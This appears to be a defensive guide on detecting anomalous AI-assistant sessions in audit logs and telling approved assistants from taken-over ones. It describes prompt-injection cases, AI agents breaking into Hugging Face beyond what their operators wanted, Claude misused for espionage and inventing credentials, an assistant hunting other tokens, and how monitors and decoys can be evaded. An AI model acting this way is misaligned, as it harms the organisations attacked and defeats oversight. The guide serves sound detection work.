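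The result also depends on how finely the software names operations. If "open invoice 2207" and "open invoice 2231" are different operations, nearly every operation looks new, but if every file read has the same name, reading a payroll file looks the same as reading an invoice. Combining the type of operation with the type or sensitivity of the resource is a reasonable compromise. Overlapping requests need a fixed order, such as alphabetical, because their order in the log may depend on differences of a few milliseconds.

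Finally, this measure looks back only one step, so it can miss an unusual sequence made up of common steps. An assistant might often look up a customer after reading an email, and often send mail after a lookup, but never have done all three in a row. Using longer histories would catch this, but would need much more data because most long sequences occur only once.

### Choosing the baseline

The table of surprises shows two quite different scores for the same session because each was calculated against a different baseline. Security software has traditionally kept one baseline per employee, which worked when only that person used the account but fails once an assistant uses the account too.

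Suppose half the sessions on the clerk's account are hers, at about one operation a minute, and half are the assistant's, at about 30. The mean rate is 15.5 and the standard deviation is 14.5. A session at 15 operations a minute looks average, although neither the clerk nor the assistant has ever worked at that rate. An intruder's script running at 40 a minute is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which most teams wouldn't investigate.

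Counting how often each rate occurs, rather than averaging the rates, would show that 15 a minute is unusual. But a script running at 30 a minute would still look normal, because the assistant regularly works at that rate under the same account.

Three kinds of baseline could replace the shared one.

| Baseline | What it requires | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ones for the employee and her assistant | An agent label or separate token | Her own habits stay visible, so an intruder working by hand still stands out | Some employees produce too few sessions, and several assistants may end up in one baseline |
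| One for each assistant, across all its users | The assistant's identity | It has plenty of data, even for an employee's first session | It mixes the work of different departments, and an update to the assistant can make it obsolete |
| One for each type of task | A way to recognise the task | It can catch an assistant that departs from the usual steps of a job | New and unusual tasks have no baseline |

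A company can use more than one baseline, because different features have different causes. The gaps, the overlaps and much of the order come from the assistant's software, so they are best compared with other sessions of the same assistant. The customers and folders it opens depend mostly on the employee's job, so they are best compared with her own history or her department's. For a weekly task such as the invoice reminders, a baseline specific to that task is worth the extra work.

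Task baselines work only if the software knows what the task is. The prompt would reveal this, but it usually isn't in the audit log. The software could group similar sessions automatically, but a misdirected session might then form a group of its own or join the wrong one. A task label that the assistant's application attaches at the start of a scheduled job is safer, provided nothing the assistant reads can change it.

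When a session has no agent label, the software can score it against both the clerk's baseline and the assistant's and keep both results.

### Combining the features and setting a threshold

The features have different units, so the software can't add them up directly. One simple method is to measure how rare each value is in the baseline and convert that rarity to bits, as with surprise.

We can score the assistant's Harlow session by comparing it with 255 of the clerk's earlier sessions. None of those was as fast, so the new session is one in 256, or 8 bits. If 31 of them had at least as high a share of failed requests, the new session is among 32 in 256, which adds 3 bits. If half of the 256 sessions began at an hour at least as unusual, that adds 1 bit, for a total of 12. Compared with 255 of the assistant's own earlier sessions, the same values might give 1, 2 and 1 bits, for a total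 of 4. The average and largest surprise can be ranked the same way and added to the total.

Adding bits assumes that the features are independent, and some aren't. Operations per minute and the median gap mostly measure the same thing, so including both would count the assistant's speed twice. Also, with 255 earlier sessions, no feature can contribute more than 8 bits, so a session twice as fast as anything in the baseline would get the same score as one a thousand times as fast. Whatever method a team uses, it should store each feature's contribution along with the total, because an analyst needs to see, for example, that 8 of 12 bits came from speed.

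The team sets the threshold by scoring normal sessions that it left out of the baseline and choosing, for example, the score that one in a thousand of them exceeds. Each baseline needs its own threshold, because an assistant that does the same job every night varies much less than one that answers anything employees ask. The number of alerts also depends on how many sessions the company has, and most alerts may be false.

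The choice of sessions the team holds back for testing can greatly change how well a detector appears to work. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors to separate normal agent sessions from attacked ones and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that used only basic log data scored 0.898 when the sessions were split at random, but 0.640 when no task appeared in both the training and test sessions, because it had largely learned which tools went with which task. A company that tests its threshold on more of the same invoice jobs could get a similarly inflated result, so it should hold back some whole types of task.

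Baselines also need updating as people change jobs and suppliers change their assistants. If the software adds every new session automatically, an intruder's activity can become part of the baseline if it increases slowly. Waiting a few weeks before adding sessions, and leaving out any still under investigation, make this harder. After an update to the assistant's model or application, starting a new baseline may be better than waiting for the old one to adapt.

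### What the basic log fields leave out

The classifier that scored 0.640 in Zavrak's experiment used the name of each tool, a number derived from the call's arguments, and the length of the response. Many audit logs offer little more. With the text of the arguments and responses, the same type of classifier scored 0.917, and a simpler method based on decision trees scored 0.975. The simpler method caught 93% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7% of the normal ones.

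This is because most of the attacks changed the content of a request or response but not which tools the assistant used. The clerk's assistant performs the same operation whether it sends a reminder to the customer or to a stranger; only the recipient's address, which is part of the content, differs. Attacks that altered only the arguments were hard to find even when the detector had the text. In one run, it caught 37% of the 57 sessions with such attacks, compared with 87% of those in which both arguments and responses had changed.

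The detector may have partly recognised one model's style of writing, as Zavrak acknowledges, because the normal sessions came from eight language models and the attacked ones from just one. The experiment also didn't use timing, so it doesn't show how much the time gaps would have added to the basic fields. Still, if an assistant follows an injected instruction at its usual speed, there is no obvious reason for those gaps to change.

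A company that doesn't want to store customer emails in a monitoring system can compute a few features from the content and discard the text. For the invoice assistant, the company could record whether each recipient's address belongs to a known customer and whether the invoice in a draft email belongs to that customer. These checks are narrower than a general classifier, but an analyst can understand them immediately.

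### Microsoft's risk detections for agents

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection builds a baseline of normal behaviour for each agent registered in Entra Agent ID and flags departures from it. Microsoft lists six detections, four of which concern the agent's own activity or its user.

| Detection | What triggers it | A possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it doesn't usually access | An employee gives it a new kind of task |
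| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | It is the end of the quarter |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach a resource it has no right to use, and fails | It looked in the wrong place |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra already considers risky | Entra was wrong about the user |

The other two are an administrator's confirmation that someone has compromised the agent and a match with attack patterns known to Microsoft.

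In May 2026 Microsoft's documentation marked all six detections as "offline", meaning that Entra works them out after the activity rather than during sign-in. Unless Microsoft has since changed this, they can help an investigator and block the agent's later sign-ins, but they wouldn't stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

These detections also rely on what the login service records. An assistant that signs in once and then reads 400 customer records has made one sign-in, so there is no spike in sign-ins. If it normally reads the customer database, the resource isn't unfamiliar either. The detections cover only agents that use Microsoft's identity platform, not an assistant working with the clerk's own token. For that assistant, the company needs scores based on logs from the accounting system, the mail server and its other systems.

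The "sign-in by risky user" detection extends suspicion about an employee's account to any agent that signs in for her. A company building its own score could do the same by raising the score of an otherwise ordinary assistant session when the employee's account has just had a suspicious login.

Analysts' decisions affect what Entra flags later. "Confirm safe" clears the risk and tells Entra to avoid flagging similar activity, while "dismiss risk" lets it keep flagging such activity. The choice needs care when an agent has done something odd but apparently harmless, because the cause may be an injected instruction that failed. Marking that activity safe could make a later, successful injection harder to detect.

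### TraceAegis and baselines for a task

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector based on the normal steps of a job rather than the habits of an account. The detector reads the tool calls that pass through a gateway between an agent and its tools, including their inputs, outputs and order. It doesn't need the prompt or the model's reasoning.

One of their examples is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It normally gets a list of valid symptoms, asks which departments suit the patient and then fetches a checklist from each one. TraceAegis learns what is normal in three steps:

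1. It assigns each tool to a level according to where it appears in past sessions. The symptom list is at the top and the recommendation below it. Orthopaedics and psychiatry share a level because the agent may call them in either order.
2. It cuts each session into short units that run down the levels. A visit to both departments becomes one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
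3. A language model summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

When a new session arrives, TraceAegis checks whether its units have occurred before. If the agent fetches a checklist before looking up the symptoms, the order is wrong and the session is abnormal. If the order is familiar, a language model compares the details with the learned conditions. A session in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail at this stage. The simple surprise score would miss this case because the operations and their order are both common.

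To test TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues simulated the hospital agent and another that handles purchase requests. Each produced 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions had an unseen, malicious sequence, and the other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong details. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis reached an F1 score of 0.965 for the hospital and 0.932 for purchasing. (The paper's introduction swaps the two scores.) Asking the same model to judge the sessions directly gave 0.850 and 0.842.

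Splitting sessions into units mattered most. Without that step, the hospital score with DeepSeek-V3 fell to 0.756, while removing the learned conditions only reduced it to 0.908. The model also made a large difference. The smallest tested, Gemma-3-27B-IT, reached just 0.739 for purchasing.

The published figures fit a test with 300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions, which would mean about 10 false alarms for the hospital (3% of normal sessions) and 21 for purchasing (7%). At those rates, a company with 10,000 sessions a day couldn't investigate every false alarm, and its employees' requests would vary more than the simulated ones.

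Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at an unnamed technology company. Testers there deliberately disrupted the agent's sequence of steps, and TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 cases. In one, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. The trial is better evidence than the simulations because the company was using the agent in production, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for it.

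TraceAegis suits agents with a fixed workflow. The clerk's invoice reminders might be fixed enough, but an assistant that takes any request would constantly produce new sequences, and TraceAegis would flag legitimate ones too. It also doesn't use timing, and its tests included no human sessions, so it can't help decide whether the clerk or the assistant acted.

Its learning rule lets new sessions add relationships between tools but never remove old ones. If the past logs a company trains on contain an attack, that attack's sequence of steps stays acceptable until someone finds it and rebuilds the baseline. The checking model also reads the tools' responses, so an attacker's text can reach both that model and the agent.

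### What the wider research covers

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) surveys 90 studies and classes only nine as detecting anomalies in an agent's execution. Four of the nine can give their result while the agent is still working. The count is incomplete, since the survey doesn't cite TraceAegis, but it suggests that research on anomaly detection is small compared with work on recording agents' activity or explaining their failures.

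Three of the nine turn a session into explicit signals, much like the features above. One detects agents stuck in a loop by looking for a series of calls that repeats with nearly the same content. This would be a useful seventh feature for catching an assistant's errors, because a stuck assistant may look normal on speed and surprise. The other six use language models or other analytical agents to judge the session in context. This context can include what the user asked for, if the log records it.

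*TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that checks an agent's steps so far at regular intervals during a session and lets the agent continue only if they are all valid. The surprise score could be used similarly, since the software can update it after every operation. Burstiness couldn't, at least early on, because measuring it requires far more gaps between operations than a session has in its first few seconds.

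The survey is less helpful on shared accounts because it covers records that agents' own software generates, whereas the clerk's accounting log mixes her entries with the assistant's. None of the survey's four categories of analysis deals with telling a person from an agent under the same login, so a team will have to test its baselines on its own labelled sessions instead of relying on published scores.

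Wang and colleagues support the emphasis on choosing a baseline. They conclude that any judgement from an agent's log depends on the reference used, and that a session can meet one set of criteria while violating another. They also warn that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that nobody recorded, and that a longer log isn't necessarily more useful.

One proposal for finding out which records matter is to withhold one type at a time and repeat the analysis. A monitoring team can do this with sessions it already knows came from the assistant or the user. If removing the failed requests makes the assistant's sessions much harder to tell from the user's, the team should make sure every system keeps logging them. If removing the hour of day changes nothing, the team can drop it from the score.

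## Telling an approved assistant from a taken-over session

A high anomaly score on an employee's account usually means that software is using the account, but it doesn't show who is running that software. Employees know about most of the programs that run on their accounts, so an analyst who treated every such alert as a break-in would mostly lock employees out of their own assistants.

A session that closely matches the assistant's baseline could still be an intruder's, because an intruder can run the same product. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 worked through Claude Code, which many companies' own developers use. The analyst therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on timing.

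### The analyst's questions, in order

The analyst should start with the quick checks that explain most alerts, unless the alert came from one of the few events that deserve one regardless of the score. These include a new login key, a new mail-forwarding rule and the use of a decoy (a fake file, account or key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use). In those cases, the analyst should start with the event itself.

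If the login service or the cloud provider attached an agent label to the session, the request very probably came through the assistant's approved route, though a thief with a copy of the assistant's token would get the same label. A missing label means little unless the company has labelled all its assistants. Names that the caller chooses are almost no evidence that a session is approved. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an AWS break-in in which the intruder called one session "claude-session". Software that recognised assistants by such names would have classed it as approved.

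To check whether the assistant's own record contains a matching task, the analyst can compare the tool calls in the application's transcript with the company's logs. If all 43 operations match a task that the clerk set a minute earlier, the alert is nearly explained. Each operation has to match, because an intruder may have been using the account at the same time as the assistant. If only 40 match, the analyst should investigate the other three.

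If no task in the assistant's transcripts explains the logged activity, that is a strong clue that the session was taken over, but the transcript might be on a laptop that is offline. A matching task doesn't prove that the clerk set it, because an intruder who controls her laptop can type a request to her assistant, and the transcript will then match the logs. The request can also include a cover story, as when GTG-1002 told Claude that it worked for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. The simplest check is to ring the clerk and ask whether she set the task, rather than email her, since an intruder in her account could reply.

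Requests from the employee's usual device and network suggest that the session hasn't been taken over, although malware on the device could also be sending them. A new network address is only moderate evidence of a takeover, because employees travel and suppliers move their servers. An assistant that runs in its supplier's cloud won't use the employee's address at all, so the company's list of approved assistants should include the addresses each one uses.

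The intruder in Brucato and Clark's case changed the source address for every request, which defeats software that groups requests by address. But one token used from dozens of addresses within minutes strongly suggests an intruder, unless the assistant's supplier spreads its requests over many servers. Elastic's security monitoring software includes a rule to detect this pattern.

The resources a session uses should fit its task. A request about unpaid invoices would explain access to the accounting system, customer records and mail, but not to a list of the company's administrators. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ recommends looking for unusual resources and for operations that make no sense given the agent's role. He also suggests checking what happened before and after, because later steps in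 an attack depend on earlier ones. A single operation can mislead, as with GTG-1002, whose software divided its attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself.

One of the most useful checks on the clerk's session is whether it created keys, changed login settings or forwarded mail. An intruder does these things to keep access after the company cancels the stolen token, and the invoice task requires none of them. The check is less useful for a developer's assistant, which may need to create a key for a new server. Elastic advises companies to keep alerts for credential theft and lasting access switched on even when an approved assistant started the process.

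Data leaving the company makes a case more urgent, but it is weaker evidence of who was responsible, since an injected email like the one in EchoLeak can also make an approved assistant send data out. A transfer to a destination the company has never used before is more suspicious than a large transfer to a familiar one.

Finding no transfer in the logs is weak evidence that no data left. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 moved data through ordinary public websites, in compressed and encrypted pieces. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decrypting the traffic.

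Access to a decoy is often the strongest clue that a session has been taken over, because no task should lead there. An assistant that searches widely may still open a decoy by accident, so an attempt to log in with a fake key is better evidence than a read of the file that contains it.

### Weighing the answers

An analyst can combine the answers by working with odds. Each clue multiplies the odds of a takeover by

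P(clue in a takeover) / P(clue in an approved session)

which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that among sessions with a score this high, 2,000 belong to approved assistants for every one that belongs to an intruder.

| Clue | How many times likelier in a takeover | Odds after the clue |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 2,000 to 1 for an approved assistant |
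| No matching task | 50 | 40 to 1 for an approved assistant |
| New network | 20 | 2 to 1 for an approved assistant |
| Decoy touched | 100 | 50 to 1 for a takeover |

A session that matches no task and comes from a new network is still twice as likely to be an approved assistant as an intruder. The decoy evidence then shifts the odds to 50 to 1 in favour of a takeover, a probability of about 98%.

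The starting odds matter as much as any clue, and few companies have had enough takeovers to measure them. If they were 20,000 to 1 against a takeover, the same three clues would give odds of only 5 to 1 in favour of one. The calculation should also include evidence that the session is approved. If an agent label were ten times more likely in an approved session than in a taken-over one, finding that label would reduce the original odds of a takeover from 50 to 1 to 5 to 1.

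### When the clues share a cause

Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the clues are independent, so that an approved session with one of them is no more likely than usual to have the others. That can easily be wrong, because one harmless change can produce all three. Suppose the supplier moves the clerk's assistant to a new server. The server has a new address, and nobody has connected it to the company's task records. The move also wipes the standing instructions that told the assistant where to find invoices, so it searches every folder and opens a decoy.

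The effect on the odds can be large. Suppose 80% of takeovers come from a new network, compared with 4% of approved sessions, which gives the ratio of 20. But half of approved sessions with no matching task come from a new network, because of moves like this one. Once the analyst knows the task is missing, a new network is only 1.6 times (80/50) as likely in a takeover as in an approved session.

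Touching a decoy becomes weaker evidence in the same way when the other two clues are already present. If 50% of takeovers and 0.5% of approved sessions touch a decoy, the ratio is 100. But if 5% of approved sessions that already have the other two clues touch one, the ratio drops to 10.

The combined ratio is now 50 × 1.6 × 10, or 800, instead of 100,000. With starting odds of 2,000 to 1 against a takeover, the odds are now 2.5 to 1 in favour of the approved assistant. The probability of a takeover falls from 98% to about 29%, which is still far too high to close the case.

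A company can check whether the clues are related by counting how often they occur together in past approved sessions. During an investigation, the analyst can look for a clue that the harmless explanation wouldn't account for. For example, a change of server could explain the address, the missing task and the wide search, but it wouldn't create a mail-forwarding rule.

The odds also compare only two causes. Odds of 50 to 1 mean that a takeover is much more likely than an approved assistant, but they don't rule out that the clerk installed an assistant nobody approved. Such an assistant would have no task in the company's records and might well run on an unfamiliar network.

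### Three intrusions from the defender's side

A case described by Brucato and Clark of Sysdig, a cloud security company, shows how little time an analyst may have to answer these questions. On 28 November 2025 an intruder entered an organisation's AWS account with keys the organisation had left in publicly readable storage. Eight minutes after stealing the keys, the intruder had created a working key for an administrator. Before that, the log showed the intruder listing resources broadly and failing to take on roles with names such as "admin". An analyst who waited for the new key to appear would have been too late to prevent administrator access.

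The intruder then used 19 identities, which Sysdig counts as five user accounts and 14 sessions under six roles. Four of the user accounts already existed, and the intruder created new keys for them. The fifth was a new account called "backdoor-admin". Software that scores each identity separately would have divided the intrusion into 19 pieces, some perhaps too short to look unusual. To connect the pieces, the software has to record which identity created or took on which others.

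Brucato and Clark infer that the intruder used a language model throughout. Their evidence includes the intruder's speed, the style of the code and attempts to enter accounts numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321, which a model might have made up. The first number is weak evidence, because AWS uses it as an example in its documentation and a person could have copied it. A script that tried to download a non-existent code library, supposedly from Anthropic, is better evidence. The organisation would have had to cancel the same keys whether or not the intruder used a model.

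Anthropic saw GTG-1002's activity as the supplier of the model the group used, Claude. It detected the group in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to the Chinese state. It says the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and the human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

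PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* says that security critics doubted the estimate. The request rate alone can't show whether the estimate is right, because ordinary scanning programs also send several requests per second and the group relied mostly on standard tools. Anthropic could see what the operators asked Claude to do, which is a better basis for an estimate, but its report doesn't explain how it arrived at the percentage.

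The report contains no logs from the victims, but they may have shown fast bursts of activity separated by waits, because the operator approved each move to a more serious stage. An approved assistant that asks its user for permission leaves the same pattern. Claude also sometimes claimed to have found credentials that didn't work, and any attempt to use them would have left failed logins.

The Hugging Face intrusion lasted much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over almost 108 hours, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds.

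Such an average is nearly useless as a threshold. It is only slightly faster than the clerk's quickest step in the Harlow job, and far slower than her assistant. The agents worked in many short-lived sandboxes (closed environments for running code) at once, so the average doesn't describe the pace of any one of them. It also covers both quiet and busy days. By noze's figures, the agents carried out 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 the next day. They were in the victim's systems for only part of the time, about two and a half days according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

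Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reads the reconstruction of the attack as showing that speed was the key difference from a human attacker. Hugging Face, the victim, puts more weight on volume. Most of the actions failed, and the few that succeeded were hidden among thousands of minor events across several systems. Volume is probably the bigger problem for a monitoring team, because no single event needed to look fast or important.

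Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses language models to sort its security alerts and discovered the break-in by correlating several signals. According to noze's summary, however, several layers of software had produced signals, but nobody had raised their severity enough, so they weren't connected during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late, and the disclosure doesn't give the delay. About two-thirds of the recovered actions fell on a Saturday or Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

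Failed and simulated operations would have helped show what the agents were trying to do. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud service as a "dry run", which tests whether an operation would work without carrying it out. An alert that counted only successful deletions would have missed all of these requests.

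Elastic lists other signs of an AI operator, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed command, but recommends them only as supporting evidence. That seems right, because an approved assistant that has lost track of its work might do the same things.

### How well decoys work against AI intruders

Decoys suit this problem because they don't depend on speed, and an agent in an unfamiliar system tends to look at a lot. In a commentary for SANS, Rob T. Lee notes that the early probes at Hugging Face were each too minor to escalate. He recommends using decoys liberally because someone touching one is a much clearer signal. Lee acknowledges that he co-wrote the review this advice comes from.

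Tracebit, which sells decoys for cloud accounts, ran the largest tests, with 951 attacks by ten AI models in an AWS test environment. The agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights. In 95.9% of successful runs, a decoy gave a warning first, a median of eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. Tracebit says the agents first touched a decoy after a median of less than two minutes. At that pace, the victim in Sysdig's case would have had about six minutes' warning, enough for an automatic response but probably not for a person who had to read the alert and find the account's owner.

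Just telling an agent that decoys might be present cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%. A more capable agent might use that knowledge to avoid the decoys. Tracebit warns that AI can quickly spot decoys that don't match the rest of the system or that nobody has opened for six months, so a company has to maintain them.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 more attacks using seven models. Every run included ordinary decoys, and some added traps meant to mislead the agent, such as a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs without the traps, and in 13 of 70 with all nine kinds of trap.

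The average doesn't show how much the models differed. OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in eight of its ten runs with all the traps, although it took 81 minutes on average instead of nine. Four other models never succeeded in 40 runs. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive. Each run was also limited to two hours, a limit that a patient intruder would not have.

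Peer-reviewed evidence is older and smaller in scale. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) tested decoys and traps designed for language models on 11 practice machines from hacking competitions, and the defences protected all 11. These machines had no employees or approved assistants, so no legitimate activity could set off a false alarm.

Tracebit's published results show how often an intruder touches a decoy, but they also omit the rate for approved assistants, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. The ratio of 100 in the odds example could be far too high for a company whose assistants search widely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an approved coding assistant that searched configuration files for other tokens after a login error. That search could have opened a decoy key as easily as a real one.

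A company can measure its own false-alarm rate by running its approved assistants for a few weeks with decoys in place. It should also place the decoys carefully. A fake customer in the customer database will turn up whenever an assistant checks every record for a missing tax number, but a fake password in a folder that no task requires should rarely cause a false alarm. Decoys that contain text meant to mislead a model need even more care, because the company's own assistant might read the text and be misled.

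### The misdirected assistant

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, working on a test that its staff had given them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later. On 19 July an internal tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. The company admits that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

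The agents were misdirected in that they pursued their task by means nobody at OpenAI wanted. Misdirected assistants are the hardest case for an analyst because most of the usual questions have reassuring answers. The table compares three ways the clerk's invoice session might go. In the second, her assistant follows instructions planted in an email and sends out the customer list.

| Question | Assistant doing its task | Assistant obeying an injected email | Intruder with the clerk's token |
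|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agent label? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Is there a matching task? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Are the device and network usual? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Do the resources fit the task? | Yes | Yes, except for the export | Often not |
| Are there new keys, login settings or forwarding rules? | No | Usually not | Often |
| Did data leave? | No, it only made drafts | Yes | Often |
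| Did the session touch a decoy? | Rarely | Rarely | Often |

The speed is normal too. Only the export and the message to a stranger look wrong, because the clerk asked for reminders. If she had asked the assistant to send the customer list to a new auditor, the log could contain the same operations. The analyst therefore has to compare what the clerk asked for with what the assistant did.

Anthropic built a check of this kind into Claude Code. Before the assistant performs a potentially harmful operation, a second model reviews the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls to decide whether the user authorised the operation. The second model doesn't receive tool results, so instructions planted in an email can't influence it directly. It also doesn't receive the assistant's explanations, which could be persuasive but wrong.

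Anthropic also tried leaving out the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for. A monitoring team with only the audit log is in much the same position because it can't see what the user asked for, which is a strong reason to keep the prompt where an analyst can find it.

In Anthropic's tests, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test may also understate the miss rate, because the sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and leaves out those nobody noticed.

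In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

People can be worse than automatic checks at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an assistant's operations during a coding job. At one point the researchers replaced a normal request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were busy with a coding job, not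 investigating an alert as an analyst would. Still, if the log shows that the clerk approved the export, that is only weak evidence that she wanted it.

The same article gives results for attacks by outsiders. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the check, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a separate evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the check switched on. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so it is hard to tell from this evaluation how much the check contributed.

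Comparing the task with the action also fails when the harmful action is the kind the user requested, such as sending a reminder, but to a false address supplied by an injected email. A checker without access to the tool results can't trace the address to its source, so the company still needs to check recipients against its customer records.

An approved assistant is hardest to tell from a taken-over session when the user's instructions are vague. If the clerk asks her assistant to "deal with whatever came in overnight", answering an emailed request for the customer list is arguably part of the task, and neither an analyst nor a second model can tell from her words that she would have refused.

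## Testing the detector and finding its errors

The example in the last section assumed that, among sessions with a high score, there were 2,000 approved ones for every takeover. A company can replace that invented figure with its own if it knows how often its detector catches a takeover, how often it flags a harmless session, and how many takeovers and harmless sessions occur in a day. It can measure the first two by testing the detector. It will still have to estimate the number of takeovers, but even a rough estimate shows whether analysts could cope with the alerts.

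### Why most alerts are false

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies an old result from statistics to security alarms. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, the test finds the one who is sick but also wrongly flags about 100 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The fallacy is to ignore the base rate (how common the disease is) and look only at the accuracy of the test.

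Suppose a company has 50,000 sessions a day and five of them are takeovers. Its detector catches 90% of takeovers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. On an average day it raises 4.5 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs more than ten analysts who do nothing else.

In general, the share of alerts that are real, which statisticians call precision, is

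(T × d) / (T × d + H × f)

where T is the number of takeovers, H the number of harmless sessions, d the share of takeovers caught and f the share of harmless sessions flagged. Because H is so much larger than T, f matters far more than d. Catching every takeover would add half a true alert a day, while cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would remove 450 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless session in 11,000.

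Five takeovers a day is also a high rate. A company with one a month would get about 15,000 false alerts that month and still have a one in ten chance of missing the takeover.

Axelsson's example is a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. He treats every ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events. If the detector catches 70% of intrusions and wrongly flags one event in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, no more than 2% are real, even if it catches every intrusion. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates ten to 1,000 times higher than his example allows. Those products are no longer in use, but the same calculation applies to current detectors.

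He acknowledges that someone using a stolen identity may well affect more than ten records, which makes his scenario a poor fit for takeovers. Counting whole sessions avoids this problem. The choice between counting operations and sessions also matters when a supplier quotes a false alarm rate, because a rate of 1% per operation is much worse than 1% per session. If each of the clerk's 43 operations had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, about 35% of such sessions would raise at least one.

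We know less about how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he used studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggest that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

*Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide for customers of the business software company Salesforce, points out that a missed breach can cost millions, whereas checking a false alert costs relatively little. This is a fair reason to check one more alert, but the argument is weak when there are 500 to check every day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms when intruders are rare. Waiting for more evidence should reduce false alarms, but the intruder in Sysdig's case needed only eight minutes to gain administrator access.

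### What assistants add and what labels recover

Now suppose that AI assistants run 10,000 of the 50,000 sessions, and that the company's detector has a speed rule that flags 95% of those 10,000. The assistants' sessions produce 9,500 false alerts and the other 40,000 produce about 400, or about 9,900 in total. That is about 2,200 false alerts for each takeover caught, close to the odds in the last section's example.

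If the company labels its approved assistants, it can switch off the speed rule for their sessions and compare each session with that assistant's own baseline. The table shows the effect if this comparison wrongly flags 1% of these sessions and the detector still catches 90% of takeovers.

| Situation | False alerts a day | Total alerts for each takeover caught |
|---|---|---|
| No assistants | 500 | 112 |
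| 10,000 assistant sessions, none labelled | 9,900 | 2,200 |
| 90% of assistant sessions labelled | 1,440 | 321 |
| All assistant sessions labelled | 500 | 112 |

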